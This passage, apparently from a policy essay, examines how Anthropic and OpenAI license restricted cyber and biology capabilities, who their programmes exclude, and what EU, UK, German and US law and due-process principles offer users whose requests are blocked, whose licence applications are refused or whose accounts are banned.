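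OpenAI has since narrowed access under both tiers. In August it described both as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November it accepted applications for Red only from organisations, although some individuals may have it as an exception. Blue also no longer covers the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. An individual researcher with Blue may therefore have to choose between the best model and one their licence covers.

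OpenAI seems more flexible than Anthropic about work for clients. Daybreak users may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, and OpenAI mentions no second application for this. Neither company lets a licence holder simply pass access on to customers.

### Licences for biology

A licence covers one subject. Anthropic's cyber licence leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a company that tests the security of machines for making DNA might need both a cyber and a biology licence.

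Biologists got this kind of permission late. In an August 2026 announcement, two months after launching Fable 5, Anthropic was still telling researchers in biology and chemistry to use its Opus models. The announcement also offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists, whom Anthropic would first verify as heads of academic or non-profit laboratories. A virologist could thus prove that they ran a university laboratory, receive a free subscription, and still have their professional questions blocked on Fable, because Anthropic had attached no permission to the verification.

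At that point Anthropic was building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic provides Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, and life scientists can now apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for the model. This is the main remedy for people whom the safety margin deliberately blocks.

OpenAI also limits its biology licence to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to prove its identity and describe a research purpose that fits its institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, quality assurance and supervised scientific education. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and name someone to watch for insider threats. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party has to be compensated, the customer covers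 OpenAI's costs.

OpenAI may, "in its sole discretion", suspend or end this access without a refund and take any other action it considers necessary for safety, security or its business. These powers are broader than those in Anthropic's cyber licence, which requires Anthropic to see a violation of its policies. A laboratory that plans a two-year project around OpenAI's access has no assurance that the access will last that long.

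Researchers who need GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, have to apply elsewhere. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, for select institutions with service agreements, which had to ask their account representative for an application. A graduate student with a personal subscription has no account representative. The student's university might qualify, but someone there would have to be willing to apply, supervise the access and accept the liability.

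### Who is left out

Individuals are the largest group that these programmes exclude from the strongest tools. This is because an organisation has a registration number, a reputation and managers who can discipline an employee, while a freelancer may have none of these. But good security research often comes from people working alone. Anthropic accepts independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people whom companies pay for reporting flaws) for Defense Access, which lets them check a reported flaw but not develop exploits or attack tools.

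Newcomers have a harder time than established firms, although public work is not always essential. An in-house team without publications or conference talks can use certificates or a redacted internal report. But a six-month-old testing firm has to wait another six months for Red Team Access if it has no accreditation, no public credit for finding a flaw and no membership of a recognised security body. It might well find a flaw and earn that credit sooner if it could use the model.

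Identity document requirements exclude another group. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs. Someone whose only ID is a paper replacement for a lost passport would fail, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic uses Persona to check identities, and an applicant's account suggests that OpenAI does too, so a person whose documents Persona can't read could have trouble with both.

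Individuals applying to OpenAI also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI requires the key because a stolen account with reduced safeguards would be valuable to criminals. This is a sensible precaution, but some keys don't qualify. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

Anthropic may reject an organisation because of its customers or country. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several such factors, including whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant can't overcome these factors with better evidence. The current page omits the list, so a firm rejected on these grounds may now find it harder to guess why.

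In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude, a user reports that Anthropic's form sent them back to Cursor to ask for access. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on access and would offer it to enterprise customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications for its two lower tiers through third-party platforms, but only if the platform takes part.

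These exclusions affect competition as well as convenience. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. If two firms bid for the hospital's contract and only one has Red Team Access, that firm can probably work faster and charge less. The other may lose the contract because of a decision that neither it nor the hospital can examine.

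Anthropic offers a partial substitute to some of those left out. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly. Business customers can therefore have Mythos scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it for an exploit. This may be better than a licence for a hospital that only wants its own software repaired, though it does little for a tester who must prove that an attack would work.

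### Challenging a refused licence

Applying for a licence lets people present facts about themselves that a classifier could not have used, and in that sense it makes a restriction contestable. But applicants have to accept the rule and ask for an exemption from it. A virologist who thinks Anthropic's safety margin is far too wide can at best get a personal exemption. The programmes may even weaken pressure to narrow the margin, because the experts best able to criticise it have much less reason to complain once they have a licence.

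A licence scheme is less useful to wrongly refused applicants if they cannot challenge the refusal. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had an "Appeals" section, in which the company said it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reporting such mistakes. Neither October version of the page has that section. The current one tells unsuccessful applicants that they can reapply after seven days.

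Reapplying is a good remedy for someone who applied from the wrong account or forgot to attach a certificate. It is much less useful to a firm that sent everything and was misjudged, because the firm would be sending the same file again without knowing what to change. Anthropic aims to review Red Team Access applications within two weeks, and applicants must wait seven days before reapplying, so a firm that was wrongly turned down would wait at least five weeks if both reviews took the full two weeks.

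OpenAI's individual applicants have fewer options. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and then receiving a message that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their "account is ineligible". A clearer photograph might solve the first problem but not the second. Support told the researcher that it could not override or explain the result, and that the process did not allow retries or appeals. Yet the application page continued to display a prompt to try again, and the researcher did so four or five times.

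The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps because they had first applied as an organisation by mistake. A colleague on the same team had got through after a few attempts on different devices, and Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. This is only the applicant's account, and it does not prove that OpenAI made an error, since passing an identity check does not guarantee approval and the two companies may apply different standards. But if there was a bug, the people the researcher could reach had no power to correct it. Staff moved the case to a private support ticket, and the problem remained, according to a later post.

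OpenAI later admitted to a different error. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, several users complain that they lost access they had held for weeks or months. OpenAI replied that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. "This was our error", it wrote, and apologised. It didn't explain whether the fault had given access to people who shouldn't have qualified or taken it from people who should have kept it.

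Either way, OpenAI asked the affected users to verify themselves again under its current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Someone who had met every condition in the spring might now have to buy a security key because of OpenAI's mistake. The apology covered people who already had access and received an email about it. It does not show that OpenAI wrongly refused new applicants such as the researcher, whose cases may have had other causes.

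OpenAI's help page on Daybreak problems sets out a slightly more lenient policy than its forum staff did. Under that policy, applicants can try again if the verification process offers another attempt, and can contact support about technical faults. But treating faults and refusals differently makes sense only if applicants can tell them apart, and the researcher's message could have meant either.

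Anthropic's stated process for failed identity checks is better. Applicants get several attempts and can then ask for help through a form. Anthropic can look at Persona's records if it needs to.

Users who obtain a licence may gain a right to have individual blocks reviewed. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from September that its recipient published, links to a form for escalating suspected false positives. It says that a team "will review the specific block". Ordinary users who send feedback about a block get no such promise. The email predates the three tiers, so the form may have changed, but licence holders still need one because Anthropic warns that it may block work their tier allows. OpenAI likewise asks Daybreak customers to report clearly defensive requests that it blocks unexpectedly.

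Licence holders, whom the provider has already decided to trust, therefore have the best chance of contesting a single block. This is partly defensible, because reviewers can rely on their checked identities and there are far fewer licence holders than users. But a freelancer who could not get a licence has neither permission to do the work nor a promise that someone will review the block.

### Safe harbours and government terms

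A licence requires advance permission, which is awkward for researchers who test the provider's own safeguards. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice looks much like someone who wants the advice, and a company may be reluctant to license research that could embarrass it.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a different kind of protection, in which AI companies would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. They argued that companies' own access programmes were an inadequate substitute, partly because a company that chooses its examiners can favour friendly ones.

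Under a safe harbour, a researcher could start without applying for a licence and would have to show good faith only if the provider objected. This would help unknown students, who might never get a licence. Attackers could also use it as an excuse, so the provider would need rules it can check afterwards, such as requiring researchers to report weaknesses promptly and avoid other people's data. Software would probably still ban the account first, so researchers would have little protection unless they could appeal to a person who would consider evidence that they had followed those rules.

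Some government agencies can negotiate the usage rules themselves, whereas a testing firm can only choose a licence tier. Since 2024, Anthropic has agreed exceptions to its usage policy with selected US government agencies, for example to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence.

In early 2026 these negotiations broke down. The US Department of Defense wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. The courts were still considering the dispute that spring.

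Both sides had a serious argument. The department objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful military operations to support. Anthropic replied that its technology was not reliable enough for some of those operations, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. An ordinary applicant can't make either argument, or threaten a provider with the loss of a government's business.

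The dispute did not end all cooperation between Anthropic and the US government. They review every application for Specialized Access together, so the government now influences who else gets a licence. Earlier in the year, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable to its approved customers, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government agreed. The customers who lost access had passed Anthropic's checks and, as far as is known, broken none of its rules. An appeal to Anthropic could not have restored their access, because Anthropic no longer controlled the decision.

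## Which rights the law gives a user of an AI service

A banned user's legal rights depend heavily on where they live. Users in the EU can rely on two laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on particular types of online service, so a user's rights under it depend on which type a chatbot is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts important decisions that software makes alone, whatever the service. Users in the United States have no general equivalent of either law and mostly depend on the contract they accepted when they signed up.

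### Duties by type of service

The DSA covers "intermediary services", which carry or store information for their users. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, as a cloud drive does. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public, as Facebook does. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. The table uses the Council of the EU's published text of the Act.

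| Article | What it requires | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A contact point where users can choose a means of communication that is not purely automated | All intermediary services |
| 14 | Terms that explain restrictions and any use of algorithms or human review, and proportionate enforcement | All intermediary services |
| 17 | A clear and specific statement of reasons for a restriction | Hosting services, including online platforms |
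| 20 | A free internal complaint system, open for at least six months after a decision | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 21 | Access to an outside dispute body | Online platforms, except small companies |

Article 17 requires the provider to state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, and why the user's information broke that rule. The provider must also disclose any use of automated means and explain how to seek redress. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account received only the category "Cyber Abuse", which would probably not meet these requirements. The requirements do not cover deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

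Article 20 is the closest the Act comes to a right to human review. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the penalty, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. But the article sets no minimum time per case and does not define what the staff must examine, so a very quick review could formally comply.

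Articles 17, 20 and 21 are also limited to restrictions that a provider imposes because information from the user is illegal or breaks its terms. They cover a ban for asking a chatbot to write malware. If a provider bans someone for living in an unsupported country or failing an age check, it can argue that none of these articles applies because the ban concerned a fact about the user rather than information from them. Some platforms have made a similar argument to the dispute bodies, saying that they punished "behaviour".

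### Is a chatbot a hosting service or a platform?

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, which lets people return to old conversations. They cite an objection by Philipp Hacker and colleagues that the model, not the user, produces the text, but reply that the user still provides the prompt. This reply seems particularly strong for bans, since providers often ban people over what they asked. If it is right, Article 17 entitles many banned ChatGPT users to reasons for the ban.

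A private chat is much harder to classify as an online platform, because a platform must make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that prompts do not meet this test, even though users can share a conversation through a link. They think public custom GPTs do meet it. These are versions of ChatGPT to which a user has added instructions or documents, and other users can find them in a public directory.

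On this reading, if OpenAI wrongly removes a teacher's custom GPT for exam practice from the directory, the teacher can complain under Article 20 and then go to a dispute body. The recruiter probably can't do either, because the CVs appeared only in private chats.

A user who does both is in a harder position. If the teacher loses the whole account over a private chat, they also lose access to the public directory. The teacher could argue that Article 20 applies because a platform has terminated their account. OpenAI could answer that the offending text was never on the platform. The Act's wording does not clearly settle this, and courts have had little chance to. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) noted in February that no court had yet applied even the Act's definition of a search engine to generative AI.

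The companies' own descriptions do not settle the question either. In its report on 2025, OpenAI lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1 as covered services. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not say which ones. On its general moderation page, OpenAI writes that it "may notify" users of its reasons, but it must do so where Article 17 applies and it has the user's contact details.

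Anthropic states that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them. The measures it describes for services under the DSA include action against accounts as well as blocking web addresses in search results, so Anthropic may accept that the DSA covers some bans. A user who wants to rely on the DSA can ask Anthropic whether it considers their ban covered.

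Article 12 is easier to apply because it covers every intermediary service. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names an AI chat as the contact point for EU users and gives a telephone number. The AI chat alone would not be enough, so compliance may depend on whether a person answers the telephone. Anthropic offers a "chat tool" but does not say on that page whether a person replies. Even a fully compliant contact point only lets the user talk to someone, who need not have the power to lift a ban.

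Enforcing these duties can be difficult. Users can complain to their national regulator, but the German regulator acted on only 1.3% of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). This figure may understate how many complaints lead to action, because regulators pass complaints about companies based in other EU countries to the regulators there.

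### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission considered ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. By September the average had risen to 185.6 million.

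The designation greatly advanced the debate about search engines but did much less to help banned users. From about January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to annual independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. None of these duties gives an individual a right to appeal a ban.

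Articles 20 and 21 are in a part of the Act that covers online platforms. Designating a service as a search engine, even a very large one, does not make it a platform. The teacher with the custom GPT therefore has the same claim after the designation as before, and the recruiter still has no clear claim under these articles.

One of the new duties requires very large services to publish a short, clear summary of their terms, including the ways users can seek redress. The summary could help someone who doesn't know that OpenAI accepts appeals by email. But OpenAI can comply by summarising the remedies it already offers.

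The designation may help users as a group. The Act requires OpenAI to assess risks to fundamental rights, among others, and to consider how enforcing its terms contributes to them. An auditor could therefore ask how often its cyber-abuse bans are wrong, and the Commission could press OpenAI to fix a classifier that keeps flagging recruiters. Like the systemic oversight that Evelyn Douek favours, these measures would not necessarily restore the account of a recruiter OpenAI has already banned.

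It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not designated it separately. Claude is further from such supervision. Anthropic calculated that its number of EU users in the six months to October 2025 was "well below" the threshold.

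### The right not to be judged by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR may be more useful to someone banned over a private chat, because it does not depend on whether the chatbot is a platform. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that meets two conditions:

- the decision is based solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way

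A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

A provider that bans millions of accounts could plausibly argue that automation is necessary to run its service. If that argument succeeds, the provider may ban people automatically but must offer them human review afterwards. If no exception applies, the automated ban is unlawful. Either result helps a user who could not reach a human reviewer, though neither guarantees that a correct ban will be lifted.

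Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals. The agricultural firm whose 70 employees lost access to Claude could not invoke it on its own behalf, although the employees might be able to. The DSA, by contrast, counts companies among a service's users.

#### Does losing an AI account matter enough?

Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. So if a provider permanently closes a subscriber's account, the subscriber has a good argument that the ban has a legal effect. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a court might take the loss of a rarely used free account less seriously.

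A user can also show that the practical effects were significant. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had automatically made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find. Mekić used the account professionally, and the court considered the effect significant even though he could still log in. A programmer who loses an AI account and months of work could make at least as strong an argument.

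Smaller restrictions, such as refusing to answer a student's question about giraffes, probably don't qualify because the user loses very little. OpenAI's seven-day cybersecurity restriction is harder to classify, since a hobbyist might only be inconvenienced while a security tester might lose a contract with a hospital.

#### When is a decision solely automated?

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about credit scores that Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* summarises. A German credit agency calculated a score, and a lender made the final decision. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

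The case does not match exactly, because an AI provider's classifier and its reviewers usually belong to the same company. But a user could rely on its reasoning if reviewers saw only a risk score and closed almost every account above 0.95. Whether the reviewers could form their own judgement matters more than how many bans they approved, because the flags might have been correct. The Dutch ruling against Uber suggests that the company should be ready to show that its reviewers formed their own judgement.

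OpenAI's report for 2024 described a more complicated arrangement, in which staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to termination, while software tracked each account's record and sent warnings. Suppose staff confirm three minor violations and software then closes the account. The user could object that nobody considered whether those violations justified a ban. OpenAI could reply that people made the judgements on which the ban depended. OpenAI's argument seems stronger than it would be if software had found the violations and staff had merely clicked to confirm them.

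#### What explanation does the user get?

The GDPR also lets people request information about how a company made an automated decision covered by Article 22. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on this right in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the ruling means that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person understands which of their data it used and how.

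The court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. For instance, a banned user might learn that the system would have left the account open if the last login had come from their usual country. The owner of a hacked account would then know what to dispute. The court did not require companies to hand over an algorithm, which few people could understand.

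If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, such as an AI provider's detection methods, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the user may see. Companies normally have one month to answer a request for personal data. OpenAI's staff sent the banned user rvarella to a privacy portal to request a copy of their data. A user in the EU could also ask for an explanation there.

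Another Austrian case may give more guidance. *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, 2025) reported that the Court of Justice would consider how far the rules on automated decisions extend to an online retailer's risk scoring. Being refused payment by invoice is a much smaller loss than being refused a mortgage, so the ruling could help place the loss of an AI account somewhere between the two.

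#### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the proposal, companies could have relied on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. A banned user would have lost one of the better arguments against an automated ban, that a provider able to employ reviewers does not need to automate bans. The user would have kept the right to human intervention after the ban.

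The Council, which represents national governments, dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 in a first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the proposal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the European Parliament come next. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new law.

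### Stronger rights for platform workers

EU law gives stronger protection to people who earn a living through an account on a labour platform. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law.

Under Article 22, an AI provider that qualifies for the contract exception may ban a user first and offer human review later, while a delivery platform must involve a person before it suspends a courier. The delivery platform must also give its reasons in writing by the day the suspension takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the courier asks for a review.

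The directive also requires that the people who oversee automated systems have the training and authority to override them, and it bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining reviewers for doing so. Such a rule would make reviewers less afraid of the consequences of restoring a fraudster's account by mistake.

These rights do not extend to people who only use AI for work. A freelance programmer may depend on Claude as much as a courier depends on a delivery app, but the programmer's clients pay for the work and Anthropic does not organise it. The rights may, however, cover someone who labels training data for AI companies through an online labour platform.

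Lawmakers could extend the directive's rule to established business users of AI, whose income may depend on their accounts, without requiring a human decision about every spammer's free account.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

German contract law has given some users a right to be heard before a suspension. On 29 July 2021, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on two cases in which Facebook had removed posts and suspended accounts for hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook could prohibit some lawful speech, but held the relevant terms invalid because Facebook had not committed itself to a fair procedure.

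The court required Facebook to tell users that it had removed a post, even if only afterwards. Before suspending an account, Facebook had to tell the user, give the reason, let them respond and then decide again. The court allowed exceptions only in narrowly defined cases. A provider that discovers an account helping with an attack in progress would presumably want such an exception, but a recruiter using an account to process CVs presents no comparable emergency.

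The rulings do not automatically apply to AI companies. The court weighed Facebook's business interests against its users' freedom of expression, which counts for less when someone talks privately to a chatbot. But it relied on rules on standard contract terms, which cover far more than social media. A German user could use the same rules to challenge the clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that lets the company end access without notice when it believes someone has broken the terms. EU consumer law also treats termination without reasonable notice as potentially unfair unless there are serious grounds, and a court might ask whether the company's belief amounts to serious grounds.

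The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but has since loosened them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may generally automate significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

A person affected by such a decision in the UK still has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a company can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve decisions without considering them. A user whom software has already banned has much the same remedies as under Article 22. The UK user mainly loses the argument that the provider should not have automated the decision at all.

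### The United States

The US Constitution guarantees due process, but only against the government. A public university that wants to expel a student for misconduct generally has to explain the accusation and hear the student's side. The Constitution doesn't require a private company to do either when it closes a user's account. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that YouTube should count as a public body because so many people speak there.

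Anthropic could raise constitutional objections when the Department of Defense designated it a supply chain risk, because the government made that decision. A user whom Anthropic bans can't raise the same objections against Anthropic. The government does help review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cyber licence, so a rejected applicant might argue that the government owed them a fair procedure. But courts usually require someone to have a legal entitlement to what they lost, and the applicant would find it hard to show one when nobody had promised them a licence.

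Most users therefore have to rely on a contract that the provider wrote. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court dismissed a writer's claims over a permanent ban. Twitter's terms allowed it to suspend accounts for any reason or none. The court also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over their decisions about other people's content.

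Section 230 does not defeat every contract claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed users to pursue claims that Meta had broken its promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. A banned ChatGPT user would have a stronger case if OpenAI had granted their appeal and then refused to restore the account, because OpenAI promises to reverse its decision when an appeal succeeds. Its statement that it "may reassess" a decision gives the user much less to enforce. *Calise* concerned social media, and Section 230 may protect an AI provider differently because the provider's own model writes the answers.

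Consumer law can help when a company misleads people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a national consumer regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and state laws often let customers sue. If a provider advertises that a person reads every appeal but software rejects them all, a customer who bought a subscription because of that promise might have a good claim. If the provider promised nothing about appeals, the customer would have to show that the procedure itself is unfair, which is usually harder.

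In February 2025 the FTC also invited complaints from people whom technology platforms had cut off, and mentioned confusing internal procedures that sometimes left users unable to appeal. The invitation did not create a right to an appeal. It was mainly about censorship of users' opinions, so a tester blocked from writing an exploit would not have been an obvious example of the people it was meant for.

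A lawsuit may cost a user more than it could recover, even if the claim is good. Suppose someone pays $200 for a year's subscription and loses the account after three months. Anthropic's consumer terms rule out refunds when the company ends a subscription for a violation, so a user who can prove there was no violation might claim the remaining $150. Small claims court could be a sensible place to do that, if the contract allows it. But these courts mostly award money, so the user might win the $150 without getting the account back.

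## What due process would require

A company can treat a user unfairly without breaking any law. People can still expect due process from it, meaning the fair procedure owed to someone before or after a decision that harms them. They might similarly expect an employer to hear a worker's side before a dismissal, even if the contract doesn't require it. But someone first has to work out what fairness requires for each kind of decision. American courts did much of this work in disputes over welfare payments.

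### From welfare offices to AI providers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. The city gave seven days' notice with reasons, and recipients could ask a higher official to review the case in writing. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. The Court held that this was too late for people with no other income, who could lose "the very means by which to live" while they waited.

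Officials now had to hear recipients in person before ending their payments, and let them question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The person deciding could not have taken part in the original decision, had to rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and had to give reasons. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed had no right to the money, and would often be unable to recover it.

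Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) explained when less would do. An agency had stopped a man's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- how much the extra safeguard would cost the government and the public

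The Court ruled against Eldridge, holding that a hearing after the cut-off was enough, even though a final decision took more than a year. The agency had sent him its tentative conclusion with reasons and invited a written reply. Disability decisions depend mostly on medical reports, which can be assessed well on paper, and anyone who won a later hearing received all the missed payments. Justice Brennan, who had written the Court's opinion in *Goldberg*, dissented because back payments could not undo the harm of losing benefits in the meantime. Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and were sleeping in one bed.

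The legal scholar Danielle Citron adapted these ideas to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She points out that weighing costs and benefits in a single case counts the whole cost of finding a software fault but only a tiny part of the benefit. Colorado's benefits system, for example, included a question for staff about whether food stamp applicants were "beggars", which neither federal nor state policy required. Hiring an expert to find such a fault might cost more than one applicant's food stamps, but correcting it helps every later applicant at almost no extra cost. Citron also wanted the software to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the software.

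In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains, they distinguish a rule, which fixes details such as deadlines in advance, from a standard, which only grants a right to contest and leaves the details for later. OpenAI's statement that it "may reassess" a decision is looser than either. Kaminski and Urban also separate the procedure for contesting a decision from the grounds for winning. An AI provider could promise an answer within 48 hours without saying what would make an appeal succeed.

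The most detailed standard written for companies is *The Santa Clara Principles*, which civil society groups launched in 2018 and expanded after a consultation in 2020 and 2021. Under the current version, a company that removes a post or suspends an account should identify the content, the clause it broke and how the company detected it. The user should be able to read this notice even after losing the account. On appeal, a person who took no part in the first decision should consider any new information and explain the result. Google and Meta endorsed the principles, but this did not protect Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, or Madison Archer, the banned beautician.

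### Five decisions

The table applies the three factors to five decisions an AI provider might make. A "hearing" here means any real chance to give one's side, usually in writing. Others could weigh the factors differently.

| Decision | Notice | Hearing | Reviewer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blocked request | Immediate, with the category | None, but a way to report mistakes | Staff who read a sample of reports | After the block |
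| Fallback | With the answer, naming the model and the category | None on a single answer, but a chance to comment on the rule | Staff who can change the rule | After the fallback, on a fixed date |
| Refused licence | A draft refusal that identifies the problem | Written reply with documents | Someone who did not assess the application | Before the refusal |
| Personal ban | The rule and the flagged messages or other grounds | Written reply with evidence | Someone who did not impose the ban | Before, for established users on non-urgent grounds; otherwise within days |
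| Organisation-wide ban | To the administrators, with the conduct and whose it was | A call or written reply | A senior employee who can restore access | Before, or within hours in an emergency |

When a classifier blocks a request, the user usually loses one answer. Even if most blocks are mistakes, few people would wait two days for a hearing about a question they could reword in a minute. But someone should read the reports users send. If an employee reads 200 of them and finds that the classifier blocks every question about snake venom, one correction may help thousands of people. The losses also add up for a user whose work the classifier blocks every day. After, say, ten similar blocks in a month, the provider could offer to have a person review them together.

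Fallback burdens the user less than a block does, as long as the notice arrives with the answer. The remaining dispute is often about the rule itself. Citron cites two Supreme Court tax cases on when a hearing is required. In 1908 the Court required one for people in Denver who faced a special tax based on facts about their own situations. In 1915 it required none for a tax increase that applied to everyone, because not everyone could have a direct voice in making a general rule.

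When a provider diverts nearly all biology questions and a student's question about giraffes falls back, the student is in the same position as the taxpayers of 1915, because no fact about the student would change the result. The provider should instead publish the rule, ask biologists and other affected users for comments, and set a date for reconsidering it. Anthropic did part of this when it consulted experts on its new biology rules, but only after the broad block had taken effect.

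Refusing a licence takes away nothing the applicant already had, although a testing firm may lose a contract as a result. The evidence is mostly certificates, company records and contracts, which can be assessed on paper as well as Eldridge's medical reports could. The default block also stays in place during the application, so hearing the applicant before deciding puts nobody at risk. The provider could send a draft refusal with its reason, for instance that it could not confirm a client reference, and allow two weeks for a reply. Withdrawing a licence is more like a ban, because the holder may have taken on work that depends on it.

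Personal bans differ most in how much harm they do. Someone who used a free account twice loses little, while a programmer may lose a year of saved work and miss a deadline. A refund can make up for the lost subscription but not for the missed deadline. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the possible length of a wrongful loss as an important factor, so a provider that decides appeals within a day can justify banning users before hearing their appeals much more easily than one that takes two months. Providers can also reduce the harm of waiting by letting banned users read and export their old conversations.

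The reason for the ban also matters. If an established customer fails an age check or appears to share an account, it is usually safe for the provider to ask for an explanation before closing the account. If someone seems to be running a fraud, the provider should stop them first and hear their side afterwards.

The provider should have to show that the user broke a rule. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* likewise puts the burden of justifying an automated decision on the AI's operator. But the user has to supply facts that only they can prove, such as a hospital's permission for a security test.

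The case for a hearing before the decision is strongest for organisation-wide bans. In an organisation of 70 people, one employee's conduct is little evidence about the other 69, and the provider can call an administrator. If a wrong ban costs each person two hours of work, worth $40 an hour, the total loss is $5,600, while an hour of a reviewer's time before the ban costs perhaps $40. If the call reliably catches mistakes, it is worth making even if only one such ban in 100 is wrong, because it prevents an average loss of $56. Meanwhile, the provider can suspend the employee it suspects. It should cut off everyone before calling only in an emergency, for example if criminals set up the company as a front or have taken over its administrator accounts.

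### What an appeal costs and what it saves

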